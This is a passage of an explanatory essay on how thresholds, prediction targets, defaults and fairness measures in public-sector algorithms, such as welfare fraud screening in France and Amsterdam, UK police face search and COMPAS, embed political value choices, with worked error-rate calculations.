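# Political value choices hidden inside technical parameters of AI-assisted governance

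## What a technical parameter is and when it is a political choice

Public agencies use software to decide which benefit claims to check, which patients to see first and whom to look up in a police database. Every such tool has parameters, which are the numbers, rules, definitions and settings that must be set before the tool can produce an output. Engineers can rightly set many of these, but some parameters settle questions on which citizens and parties disagree, such as how many honest people the state may investigate to catch one cheat. An engineer who sets such a parameter makes a political choice, even if nobody notices. Increasingly, AI systems make such choices by filling gaps in their instructions.

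Officials made such choices long before they had computers. *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support* (2018), a study of decision tools in the public sector, cites public administration research that found civil servants exercise values mainly where the rules leave them discretion, and much less in high-level rule-making. When leniency is built into a software parameter, it applies to every claim in the city rather than to one caseworker's files. *Algorithms and Decision-Making in the Public Sector* (Levy, Chasalow and Riley, 2021), a survey of the research, likewise notes that an algorithm repeats its flaws across contexts and over time.

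### What one request leaves open

Suppose a town council pays out income support and has a dozen inspectors, with far more claims than they can check. The council gives an AI system access to its records and asks it to build a tool that picks which claims to investigate for fraud. To do this, the AI must make at least six decisions that the council never mentioned.

It has to decide what counts as fraud. Fraud normally requires intent, so a mother who forgets to report her son's summer job has been overpaid but has not committed fraud. The French family-benefit offices, the Caf, which pay 13.8 million households a month, make this distinction explicitly. *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining Données entrantes » 2026*, their public description of their risk model, states that nearly all their checks look for errors in declarations. In 2024, only 7% of the checks prompted by the previous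 version of the model led to a finding of fraud. Even so, the national office, Cnaf, included the new version in an April 2026 press kit on fighting fraud, while describing it as a tool for correcting errors. If the council's AI treats every wrong payment as fraud, and France is any guide, most of the people its inspectors visit will never be accused of fraud.

Officials must also choose which records the model learns from. Amsterdam used its own past investigations for Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications that the city piloted in 2023 and then dropped. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city trained it on 3,400 of these cases. But past investigations cover the people whom officials already suspected. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*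 found that more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while the city's caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries. The French offices instead used 12,000 files from two yearly surveys in which they check claimants at random. These files give a far better picture of the whole population, but collecting them meant checking thousands of people who were not under suspicion.

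Building a predictive model also requires choosing a prediction target, the recorded outcome that the model is trained to predict. The target is often a stand-in for the outcome that matters to policymakers, because that outcome isn't recorded. Amsterdam's target was the "investigation worthy" label, which the city admitted its staff had applied subjectively. The French target is an overpayment that totals at least €600 and has lasted at least six months. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) scores requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main British benefit, and the legal magazine Counsel reports that its model was trained on past fraudulent claims. All three agencies are concerned about wrong payments, but their models have different targets.

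A model like these gives each claim a score, so the AI needs a threshold, the score at or above which the tool treats a case differently. In Amsterdam the threshold was 0.56. At any threshold, the council's tool will produce false positives, claims that it wrongly flags, and false negatives, claims that it should have flagged but missed. A lower threshold produces more false positives and fewer false negatives. None of this requires machine learning. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) examines a profile for checking student grants that calculated scores using a simple formula with fixed factors. Someone had to choose the formula's values, which included a factor of 1.2 for students in the lowest levels of vocational education, a factor of 1.0 for students in higher professional education, and a score of 80 for placing a student in the "very high risk" group.

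In Amsterdam, a flagged claim went to human review and was not automatically rejected. The city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, describes one employee who checks whether the case deserves investigation, another who investigates and a third who decides. But investigators can ask for bank statements and visit homes, and payments may wait in the meantime. The default action, which is what happens when nobody intervenes, is therefore important. If the inspector is ill and the file sits unopened for a month, the council's tool can either release the money or hold it back, and the AI has to program one or the other. The choice matters especially for British advances, which DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the department's public record of the tool, describes as help with bills before the first payment arrives. The department's fairness assessment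 of the model therefore considers how promptly the department pays people whom the model refers for review.

Finally, the AI needs a measure of success. It will probably build many versions of the tool and keep the one that scores best on some formula. That formula, including the weights on its parts, is called the objective function, and it defines what the system maximises or minimises. It could count the euros recovered or the share of investigations that find an error, or it could subtract points for each honest claimant who gets a visit. A council that counts euros will get a different tool from the same records than one that counts undisturbed claimants. Amsterdam wanted fewer people investigated and a higher share of rejections among them. The Caf track, among other things, how many of the checked files contain an overpayment and how large the sums are, and they compare the model with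 a random draw and with picking the households that receive the most.

Before any of these decisions, the council had already chosen to use a predictive model, without remarking on the choice. Mitchell and colleagues, in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018), observe that technical work on fairness usually takes as given a model's goal, the people it covers and the actions open to officials, though all three are choices. Levy and colleagues add the choice of whether to use a predictive model at all. In March 2022, Amsterdam's Participation Council, an advisory committee that includes benefit recipients, asked the city to stop. The committee argued that screening everyone with an algorithm was disproportionate when only around 3% of applications were fraudulent, but the city continued.

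### Facts, small preferences and disputes among citizens

Some parameters have a right answer, and the AI did not need to ask the council about those. For example, the French model raises a household's risk score if a child over 19 lives there. Choosing that age involved very little judgement about young adults. The statisticians tried 18, 19 and 20, found that all three helped to predict large overpayments, and kept 19 because it had the strongest correlation with the target. Anyone who doubts this can run the numbers again. Engineering needs fix other parameters in the same way. If the council's payment system stores dates in one format, the tool has to read that format. Still, 19 was the right answer only *given* the target. If the Caf had been looking for something else, the best cut-off might have been different, so even a factual parameter can depend on a choice that somebody made earlier.

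A value-laden parameter is one that can't be set on facts alone, because setting it ranks one good or group above another. Many of these parameters do not matter. Suppose a council's inspectors visit everyone on a weekly list, and an AI decides the order. Sorting by street saves walking, while sorting by error score gets the inspectors to the most likely errors by Monday. Facts alone can't settle whether saving the inspectors some walking is worth more than reaching those errors a few days sooner. But everyone on the list gets a visit by Friday either way, and political parties won't campaign on the order of visits, so the AI should simply choose one.

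The same setting can matter when capacity is short. French inspectors cannot visit everybody, and the Caf explain that they plan their rounds partly to save travel and may depart from the ranked list. The route therefore has some influence on who gets inspected.

The council's tool could look only for people who receive too much, or also for people who receive too little. The French model targets overpayments alone. The Caf's reasons are that overpayments are more common and that about 60% of them remain uncorrected after two years, against 10% of underpayments. These facts make the choice defensible but do not settle it. A quarter of the money that the offices put right through their checks was owed to claimants, and someone who thinks a welfare office's first duty is to see that nobody goes short could accept all these figures and still want a different tool. (The Caf do use their data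 separately for campaigns that tell people about benefits they could claim.) Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised Amsterdam, asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to assistance but never apply.

*Family Branch of the French Welfare System* (2022), by the campaign group La Quadrature du Net, goes further in attacking the earlier French model. It argues that the agency chose to target errors rather than fraud because errors are more frequent and need no proof of intent, so checks bring in more money, and that managers then passed this choice off as a problem for statisticians. The claim about motive is the group's interpretation, and the Caf would say it is trying to pay everyone the right amount. Both sides agree on what the model targeted but disagree about what a welfare office is for, and more data would not settle that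 disagreement. Hatipoğlu's *Wicked problems are not algorithmic puzzles* argues that data can inform a choice between fiscal responsibility, social protection and dignity but cannot rank them.

A parameter like this one is politically salient, meaning that it is value-laden and its setting is important and disputable enough that an authorised body should decide it. It is hard to say how important and disputable a setting must be. American administrative law already contains a rough version of this distinction. Levy and colleagues explain that agencies must often record their reasons and involve the public when they make substantive policy decisions, but that buying software is usually exempt because it counts as internal management. Following critics of this practice, they treat a decision as policy when it affects rights or values, involves an ethical trade-off or allocates valuable resources.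 By that test, the council's choice between overpayments and underpayments is policy, unlike its choice of date format.

A parameter doesn't need a vote just because it isn't neutral. One could object that the middle category evades the question, and that every parameter is political if one looks hard enough. *From Pre-labeling to Production* (2025), a paper on machine learning in public agencies, gives the objection some support. It describes engineering decisions as rarely neutral, because even the way a team balances its training examples can affect how easily an auditor can check the system later and what it costs to run. That seems correct, but if an AI brought four hundred settings to the council, the council would hurry through all of them, including the one about underpayments.

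A parameter can also move from one category to the other over time. The Caf kept the €600 limit from the 2018 model after looking at alternatives. Benefits have risen with inflation since then, so €600 is worth less, and the Caf acknowledge that the model may now target more people even though the limit is the same. In the survey data behind the new version, 18% of files fell within the target.

### What a hidden value choice is not

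A value choice is hidden when somebody sets a value-laden parameter and nobody with the authority to decide the matter realizes there is a choice to make. This is different from a bug, bad data or a cover-up, which people tend to blame when a screening tool causes a scandal.

During the Covid-19 pandemic, Stanford's medical center used an algorithm to allocate vaccines, and it placed high-level administrators ahead of frontline workers. Staff blamed a "very complex algorithm" that "clearly didn't work right", but Levy and colleagues recount that it had worked exactly as specified, following rules set by the center's own decision-makers. A coding error makes a program depart from what its designers specified, and a programmer can fix it by finding the faulty line. Here the rule about who comes first needed correcting, and only the people in charge of that rule could correct it.

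Biased data is a harder case, because it comes in two forms. Selection bias arises when the records cover some people more than others, and better collection can correct it. The French random sample does this, at least for the problem of learning only from people who were already suspected, but it doesn't show whether €600 is the right limit or whether underpayments should count. Historical bias remains even when the measurement is perfect, because the recorded past was itself undesirable in some way. Levy and colleagues suggest that using historical data at all expresses at least a willingness to repeat parts of the past. If they are right, some of what people call biased data is a value choice that better records would not remove.

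Deliberate concealment means that somebody knows the parameters and keeps them from the public. The French agency at one stage gave journalists its source code with the scoring variables blacked out, according to Lighthouse Reports' *France's Digital Inquisition*. The coalition around La Quadrature du Net reports that the agency published the code of its current model only on 15 January 2026, after earlier refusals. In Britain, the DWP went to court to keep details of the risks in its advances model secret, according to Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk*. Trendall's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (2026) reports that the model was still in use in April 2026. Disclosure laws and judges are the right remedy for secrecy.

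Remedies for secrecy would not have been enough in Amsterdam, where little was secret. The city handed over code and documents as soon as journalists asked, tested the model for bias and consulted outside experts. Yet Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, heard of the project only in the month the pilot was due to start, after years of work, and felt that the council was "being informed" when it should have had a say. She worried that all the careful protocols had obscured questions on which the city had never set a policy, such as what profiling it thinks justified and what it means by bias. Somebody has to recognise such choices and bring them to the people entitled to make them, preferably before the tool is built.

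The people who build these systems may not often recognise such choices as political. For *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019), Passi and Barocas spent six months with a corporate data science team. They found that the way the team defined its problems was always open to negotiation, but that explicit ethical considerations rarely entered into it. The study covered one company, not a welfare office, so its findings may not generalise far. Still, those data scientists had to argue with colleagues about what they were predicting, whereas the AI in the invented council could settle all six decisions in an afternoon without discussing them with anyone.

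That raises two questions. The first is how a threshold, target, weight or default comes to decide a political matter, and how much depends on it. The second is what an AI that builds or runs such tools should do when it finds such a parameter and its instructions don't cover it.

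## Thresholds and the price put on each kind of error

The threshold in the council's tool is a number between 0 and 1 that a programmer can change in a second. Its political content is easier to calculate than that of any other setting. Anyone who knows the threshold can work out how bad the council must consider missing a wrong payment, compared with investigating an honest claimant, to justify it.

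### From prices to thresholds and back

The calculation requires a calibrated score, p, meaning that about 30% of claims with a score of 0.3 contain an error. Let C_FP be the total harm from a false positive and C_FN the total harm from a false negative. C_FP includes a claimant's worry and late rent as well as the inspector's wasted afternoon.

If the council flags a claim, the chance that the claimant did nothing wrong is 1 − p, so the expected cost of flagging is (1 − p) × C_FP. If the council leaves the claim alone, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Flagging is at least as good when

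(1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN

which rearranges to

p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The right-hand side is the threshold that minimizes the total harm from both kinds of mistake. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it is 0.5. If missing an error is four times as bad as bothering an honest person, it is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2.

The formula also gives the ratio C_FN / C_FP implied by a threshold t, which is (1 − t)/t. A council that sets the threshold at 0.2 acts as if a missed error were four times as bad as a needless investigation, and one that sets it at 0.9 acts as if a missed error were a ninth as bad. Amsterdam's threshold of 0.56, if its score had been a calibrated probability, would have implied that a wrongful flag was about 1.3 times as bad as a missed case. That weighting would have affected who was investigated even if nobody in the city had considered it.

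The formula simplifies by treating a missed overpayment of €50 as just as bad as one of €5,000, and by assuming that the council has enough inspectors. If the dozen inspectors can only handle 500 files, they'll take the 500 with the highest scores, and an engineer could fairly say that staffing set the threshold. But then whoever decided to hire a dozen inspectors rather than thirty helped decide how much weight each kind of error gets.

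### Ten thousand claims

Suppose the council has 10,000 claims and a well-calibrated tool. The tool gives 500 claims a 60% risk of containing an error, 1,500 a 30% risk, and the remaining 8,000 a 5% risk. The three groups therefore contain 300, 450 and 400 errors, or 1,150 in all. Two engineers propose different thresholds.

| Threshold | Claims flagged | Honest claimants investigated | Errors missed | Mistakes in total |
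|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500 | 200 | 850 | 1,050 |
| 0.2 | 2,000 | 1,250 | 400 | 1,650 |

The lower threshold catches 450 more errors and sends inspectors to 1,050 more honest people, or 2.3 for each extra error caught. It is therefore better only if missing an error is more than 2.3 times as bad as a needless investigation.

Accuracy can't settle which threshold to use. A threshold of 0.5 produces 600 fewer mistakes, but that total counts every mistake equally, and the engineers disagree about whether the mistakes are equal. More data wouldn't settle it either, because the risk estimates in the example are already exactly right.

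Suppose a visit costs the council €200 and each error it finds is worth €1,000. In the middle group, a visit brings in €300 on average, for a profit of €100, so on financial grounds the council should visit all 1,500 households. However, this calculation leaves out the trouble a visit causes an honest household. Seven in ten households in the middle group are honest, so if the council values that trouble at more than about €143 each, it should visit only the 500 with the riskiest claims. Researchers could ask people what they would pay to avoid a visit, but people on income support can't pay much for anything, so a council that used their answers would count their trouble for less because they are poor. Facts about cost can narrow the dispute a great deal, but the council would still have to choose a figure for the trouble, and parties that disagree about welfare will choose different ones.

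### The British police and their face search

British police chiefs had to make a choice like this for a national face-search system. When police have a picture of somebody they can't identify, for example from CCTV, they can compare it with about 19 million custody photos in the Police National Database. They run around 25,000 such searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the software, which is made by Cognitec. The software scores how similar two faces are, and a search returns candidates whose score exceeds a threshold. A false positive is a search that returns somebody when the person in the picture isn't in the database. It may harm a stranger with a similar face whom the police once took into custody.

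The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, to test the software. *Biometrics*, a minister's answer to a parliamentary question (Hanson, 2025), dates the first findings to between March and October 2024. The account that follows relies mainly on internal police documents described in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian. In September 2024 police chiefs learned that the system was more likely to suggest wrong matches for pictures of women, Black people, and people aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold. The share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the NPCC reversed the change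 the following month.

The police inspectorate, HMICFRS, gives slightly different dates. Its November 2026 report found that the NPCC told chief constables about the higher threshold in November 2024 and lowered it later that month, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*. On either account, the stricter setting lasted only weeks.

The documents describe the trade-off unusually openly, recording that the higher threshold "significantly reduces the impact of bias" but had "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". They don't state how many of the lost candidates were the right person. The inspectorate says that successful matches fell along with false ones, so the police did lose useful results.

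The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives a better idea of how lowering the threshold trades missed matches for false positives. The laboratory reused photos of 401 volunteers, collected for the Metropolitan Police in 2022, and searched for these people in a set of about 180,000 images, 3,513 times with the volunteer's own photo in the set and 3,914 times without it. At a threshold of 0.9, the software found the right person in 91.9% of the searches with the photo and returned no false positives in those without it. At 0.8, it found 99.0%, with false positives in 2.7% of the searches without the photo. At 0.7, it found 99.8%, with false positives in 32.6%.

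We can use these rates to calculate the tradeoff between errors at each step down in the threshold. Similarity scores are not probabilities, so the formula doesn't apply directly, but the same reasoning does. Suppose the person is in the database in half of 10,000 searches.

| Lowering the threshold | Extra correct matches | Extra false positives | False positives per extra correct match |
|---|---|---|---|
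| from 0.90 to 0.85 | 275 | 10 | 0.04 |
| from 0.85 to 0.80 | 80 | 125 | 1.6 |
| from 0.80 to 0.75 | 25 | 520 | 21 |
| from 0.75 to 0.70 | 15 | 975 | 65 |

Almost anyone would accept the first step. The last step adds 65 searches that point to strangers for each additional correct match, which might be reasonable in a murder inquiry but seems hard to defend for shoplifting. A single national threshold applies to both crimes. The ratios will differ in real use, because CCTV images are often worse than the mostly good test photos, and because a database of 19 million faces contains far more lookalikes than one of 180,000.

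The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell the reporters which threshold is in force, but the Home Office says it returns the true match in over 99% of searches where there is one. In the laboratory's test, the software reached that rate at a threshold of about 0.8, so the police are probably using a threshold near 0.8 or lower.

False positives vary widely by race and sex. At 0.8, searches for Black women who were not in the database returned somebody 9.9% of the time, against 0.4% for Black men, 3.0% for Asian women, 5.3% for Asian men, 0.1% for white women and none for white men. Wilding and Boffey's statement that the rate for Black women was almost 100 times that for white women is therefore correct, though 0.1% rests on so few cases that the exact multiple means little. At 0.7, the rates for these two groups were 71.6% and 14.9%, so the ratio was much smaller even though the gap in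 percentage points was much larger. Most of the people wrongly returned belong to the same group as the person in the picture. The laboratory also calculated that if police searched for the same mix of people that they arrest, Black women would make up 9% of the top-ranked candidates in false positives at 0.7, although they are only about 1% of the people in the arrest figures.

A high threshold also affects groups unevenly. At 0.9, the software wrongly returned nobody, but it missed 13% of the Black volunteers, 9% of the white ones and 2% of the Asian ones. Removing the gap in one kind of error therefore created a gap in the other (some measures of fairness conflict mathematically).

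### The case for the lower threshold

The police and the Home Office have a serious defence. A trained user looks at each candidate, an investigating officer looks again, and both must treat a match as intelligence that needs other evidence to back it up. If these checks work, a false positive usually takes up a few minutes of an officer's time, while a missed match may leave a rapist unidentified. In the formula, the checks make C_FP small, which justifies a low threshold. The NPCC's lead for the database, whom DESIblitz quotes, presented the return to the old setting as a balance struck to protect the public. According to the documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025.

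How small C_FP is depends on how well the checks work, and the inspectorate found problems with them. Investigators did not always corroborate a match before acting on it. In a Home Office survey of the database's users, about a third wrongly thought that a match counts as evidence of identification or were unsure whether it does. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* adds that inspectors found a few cases in which officers relied too heavily on the software and took inappropriate action, and that 22 forces submitted incomplete returns on their mandatory audits or none at all. The inspectorate could not establish whether the bias had led to any wrongful arrests. With records this incomplete, the absence of reported wrongful arrests is weak evidence that there were none, and a count of wrongful arrests would also omit people whom the police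 questioned and let go.

A chief constable sets the threshold for all forces on the NPCC's behalf, balancing the equitability of searches against the need to find true matches, according to *Police* (Jones, 2026), an answer to Parliament from the policing minister. The Home Office issues no guidance on thresholds. By late 2024 the people making this choice understood it well, but few others knew that there was anything to decide. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy information commissioner said that her office, the data protection regulator, had only just learned of the bias despite regular contact with the Home Office and police. The *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report* (Preston, Lowe and colleagues, 2025), from the commissioners elected to oversee the police, attributed the lack of any proven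 harm to luck and complained that nobody had told the affected communities. A chief constable may well be a proper person to run a search system, but it is much less obvious that one should decide privately how many innocent Black women may turn up in searches for each extra suspect found.

Better software can narrow the dispute. The Home Office has bought a replacement from Idemia. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that, in the laboratory's test, the new software found every person it should have and returned no false positives for any group across a wide range of thresholds. Within that range, there was no need to trade missed matches against false positives, at least on the test photos. That trade-off may well return with blurred CCTV pictures, and somebody will have to set the threshold again.

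Police forces do not have the new algorithm yet and still use the old one, at what Big Brother Watch calls "biased settings". In late 2025 the Home Office expected the new algorithm to be working in 2026, and in March 2026 Jones told Parliament that police would test it in the coming months. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), dated 4 November, promises it to forces from 2027, along with a specific law on facial recognition, an independent watchdog and compulsory testing for bias.

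### A cut-off in American prisons

In the United States, a tool called PATTERN scores federal prisoners on how likely they are to be rearrested or returned to custody after release. When Covid-19 reached the prisons, the Department of Justice gave priority for home confinement to people in the "minimum" risk category. Gerchick, Buskey and colleagues, writing for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), state that the department reportedly changed the cut-off for that category in secret, so that far fewer people qualified. The ACLU is a campaigning organisation, and its account gives neither the old cut-off nor the new one.

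Supporters of PATTERN defend it by citing its "area under the curve", which is the probability that a randomly chosen person who returned to prison had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. This measure depends only on how the tool ranks people, not on where the cut-off is set. An agency could halve the number of people it considers for release by moving the cut-off, and the area under the curve would stay the same.

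### Can experts leave the price to others?

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher of science Richard Rudner argued that no evidence ever proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. A scientist should want more evidence before declaring a drug free of poison than before declaring a batch of belt buckles free of defects. Philosophers now call this the argument from inductive risk. Whoever sets a threshold makes the same decision in numerical form, once for thousands of cases.

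Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956, in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do. He pointed out that a single hypothesis bears on many decisions with different stakes, so how much it matters to be wrong about it depends on the decision. This applies fairly well to the council, where a 30% risk of error might justify a friendly letter but not a home visit. An engineer who reduces that 30% to "flagged" or "not flagged" discards the information the council needs to choose between a letter and a visit. On Jeffrey's view, the engineer should report the 60%, the 30% and the 5%, and let the councillors decide how serious each kind of error would be.

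Rudner anticipated this reply and argued that reporting a probability already means accepting a hypothesis about what the probability is. That can sound like a debating trick, since a person can hold a degree of belief without first accepting a theory about it. Heather Douglas gave the argument more substance in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). In one of her cases, from studies of whether dioxins cause cancer, pathologists counted different numbers of tumours in the same slides of rat livers. A pathologist who counts borderline slides as tumours will produce more false alarms and fewer misses than one who doesn't. Those judgements are already in the data before anyone calculates a probability. Justin Biddle's *On Predicting Recidivism* (2020) extended the argument to machine learning. Developers of a tool that predicts reoffending must choose the data and decide what counts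 as reoffending, and different reasonable choices give the same person different scores.

The council's 30% figure has the same weakness. Suppose 150 of the 450 errors in the middle group resemble that of the mother who forgot her son's summer job, and the officials who labelled the old cases could reasonably have chosen not to count them as errors. If they had, the group's risk would be 20%, and a council with a threshold of 25% would leave all 1,500 households alone.

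The rejoinder shows that probabilities carry some value judgements, but it doesn't follow that engineers may as well set the threshold too. Under Jeffrey's division of labour, the council chooses between 200 and 1,250 needless investigations, which is most of what it would want to argue about, as long as someone also tells it about the 150 borderline files.

His advice is harder to follow with the face search. Without a threshold, every search returns somebody, and whichever officer is looking at the faces has to decide. Telling that officer how likely a match is to be right would be better, but the same score corresponds to different probabilities for different people. If half the people in the pictures are in the database, the test results at a threshold of 0.8 imply that when a search for a Black woman returns anybody, it returns only the wrong people about 9% of the time, compared with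 about 0.1% for a white woman. To report an accurate probability, the software would have to consider the race and sex of the person in the picture, and many people would object to police software that did so.

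## Error rates that cannot be equal for every group

When a tool makes more mistakes about some groups than others, as the police face search does, the council might tell its AI to build a fair one. That instruction is incomplete, because there are several ways to check whether a tool treats two groups equally, and a tool that passes one check will usually fail another. If the council doesn't say which check matters, the AI has to choose.

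### Two groups of a thousand claims

Suppose 1,000 of the council's claims come from immigrants, many of whom fill in the form in their second language, and another 1,000 come from people born in the country. Of the immigrants' claims, 30% contain an error, compared with 10% of the others. For both groups, 60% of the claims that the council's tool flags contain an error, and the tool misses 40% of the claims that contain one.

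| | Immigrants | Native-born |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with an error | 300 | 100 |
| Errors flagged | 180 | 60 |
| Correct claims | 700 | 900 |
| Correct claims flagged | 120 | 40 |
| Share of correct claims flagged | 17.1% | 4.4% |

An immigrant who filled in the form correctly is therefore almost four times as likely to be flagged as a native-born person who did the same. Nobody programmed the tool to be harsher on immigrants, and the disparity can arise even if the tool has no data on who is an immigrant.

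Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general rule:

FPR = (p / (1 − p)) × ((1 − PPV) / PPV) × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of a group's claims that contain an error. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged claims that contain an error. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of claims with errors that the tool misses. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of correct claims that the tool flags.

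The formula follows from counting claims. In a group of N claims, pN contain an error, and the tool catches pN × (1 − FNR) of them. For each error it catches, it also flags (1 − PPV)/PPV correct claims, which is two-thirds of a claim in the example. Dividing the number of wrongly flagged claims by the (1 − p)N correct ones gives the false positive rate. In the example, the last two factors are 0.67 and 0.6 for both groups, while the first, p/(1 − p), is 0.43 for immigrants and 0.11 for the native-born.

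A better tool would narrow the gap. If 95% of flags were right and the tool still missed 40% of errors, the false positive rates would be 1.4% and 0.4%. The ratio between them would be the same, but far fewer people would get a pointless visit.

The council could also insist on equal false positive rates and give up something else. To lower the immigrants' rate to 4.4% while keeping 60% of flags right, the tool would have to miss 84% of the errors in immigrants' claims. Or it could raise the native-born rate to 17.1% by flagging another 114 correct claims. Even if it caught every native-born error, only 39% of its flags in that group would be right. The first option costs the council money, and the second sends inspectors to more people just to make the rates equal. Some voters would accept either option to stop the state from troubling honest immigrants more than anyone else, and others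 would accept neither.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about scores before anyone applies a threshold to them. They consider three conditions: the score is calibrated within each group, the average score for claims with an error is the same in both groups, and the average score for correct claims is the same in both groups. No score can meet all three unless the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly.

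The proof is short. Let x be the average score of claims with an error and y the average score of correct claims, and suppose each is the same in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p, so p = px + (1 − p)y, which rearranges to p/(1 − p) = y/(1 − x). The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal too, unless x = 1 and y = 0, which describes a tool that never makes a mistake. Kleinberg and his co-authors also show that a tool can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the tool makes almost no mistakes.

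### Why both sides were right about COMPAS

This work grew out of a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores American defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with whether they reoffended over the next two years. As Chouldechova recounts, the journalists found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk, while those who did reoffend were about half as likely as their white counterparts to have been rated low-risk. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black people.

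Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both races. Flores and colleagues found that the tool was also calibrated. Chouldechova then reanalysed the records of 6,150 defendants and confirmed the earlier findings. The tool was roughly calibrated, its high-risk ratings were equally reliable at any cut-off of 4 or more, and its error rates differed by race at every cut-off. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so the tool could not have had both equally reliable high-risk ratings and equal error rates.

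Northpointe measured roughly how often people with a high score reoffend, which is what a judge who sees such a score wants to know. A defendant who will not reoffend needs ProPublica's figure, which gives the chance that the tool will label him dangerous anyway.

The difference in base rates explains only part of the gap in false positive rates. If the tool had been equally reliable for both races and had missed the same share of reoffenders in each, its false positive rate would have been about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The actual gap was wider, mainly because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders. Equal reliability made some imbalance in error rates inevitable, but it did not determine how much of that imbalance would be in false alarms and how much in misses.

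Some critics argued that ProPublica should have set the cut-off for "high risk" at 7 rather than 4, but the gap in error rates between groups persists at 7. Chouldechova adds that the higher cut-off fits poorly with estimates that missing a reoffender is at least 2.6 times as bad as a false alarm, and perhaps more than 15 times.

Which error rate matters also depends on what officials do with the score. Chouldechova's analysis covers uses where a high score brings a stricter penalty, such as higher bail or a longer sentence. But American federal courts use another score, the PCRA, to direct efforts at reducing reoffending, and there a high score may bring help. Then someone wrongly rated high-risk gets support he didn't need, and the person with a grievance is the one wrongly rated low-risk. An engineer who had the data but didn't know what the score was for could not tell which difference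 in error rates between groups to close.

### Amsterdam picks a measure

Amsterdam's officials compared several measures when they built Smart Check, and they gave reasons for the one they chose. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. Leaving these out didn't make the results equal, because other facts are correlated with them. Lighthouse Reports obtained these figures for the original model:

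| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flagged applicants who were wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of all applicants who were wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on three of these measures, but Dutch applicants fared worse on the second, the false discovery rate, because a flagged Dutch applicant was more likely to have done nothing wrong. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data were labelled worth investigating, against 47% of the Dutch, so the city could not have made every measure equal for both groups at once.

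The city chose the third measure, the false positive share. Its officials had considered the burden a groundless investigation places on people and wanted to spread it evenly across groups. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it was too narrowly focused on efficiency.

The false positive share divides the number of wrongly flagged claims by everyone in the group, including those whose applications contained errors. The false positive rate in Chouldechova's formula, which is easily confused with it, divides only by those whose applications were correct. Suppose the invented council wrongly flagged 80 claims in each of its two groups. The false positive share would be 8% in both, but the false positive rate would be 11.4% for immigrants, who had only 700 correct claims, and 8.9% for the native-born. A system can therefore satisfy Amsterdam's measure while honest applicants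 in one group are more likely to be wrongly flagged than those in the other. Someone who cares about each honest applicant would probably object to this, though someone who cares about how groups fare might not.

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and its experts rechecked the flagged ones without any consequences for the applicants. The results looked bad for migrants. The team then gave more weight in training to past Western applicants whom officials had labelled worth investigating, and less to past non-Western applicants with that label. It did the reverse for applicants without the label. This weakened the link the model had learned between a migration background and suspicion.

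The reweighting worked on the old applications by the city's measure, but the gap in false discovery rate between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. The gap between full-time parents and other applicants also widened, which the city didn't notice because it never checked whether applicants had children. De Zwart, the digital rights advocate, warned in a letter that equal treatment of migrants overall could still hide unfairness to migrant women, or to those in particular postcodes.

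The model then screened live applications in the summer of 2023, and the bias reversed. These are the groups that were wrongly flagged more often at each stage, according to Lighthouse Reports and the Pulitzer Center:

| Stage | Groups wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers, before the model | Women; Dutch nationals |
| Original model | Men (14% more often); non-Dutch nationals (30%); people with a non-Western nationality (almost twice as often) |
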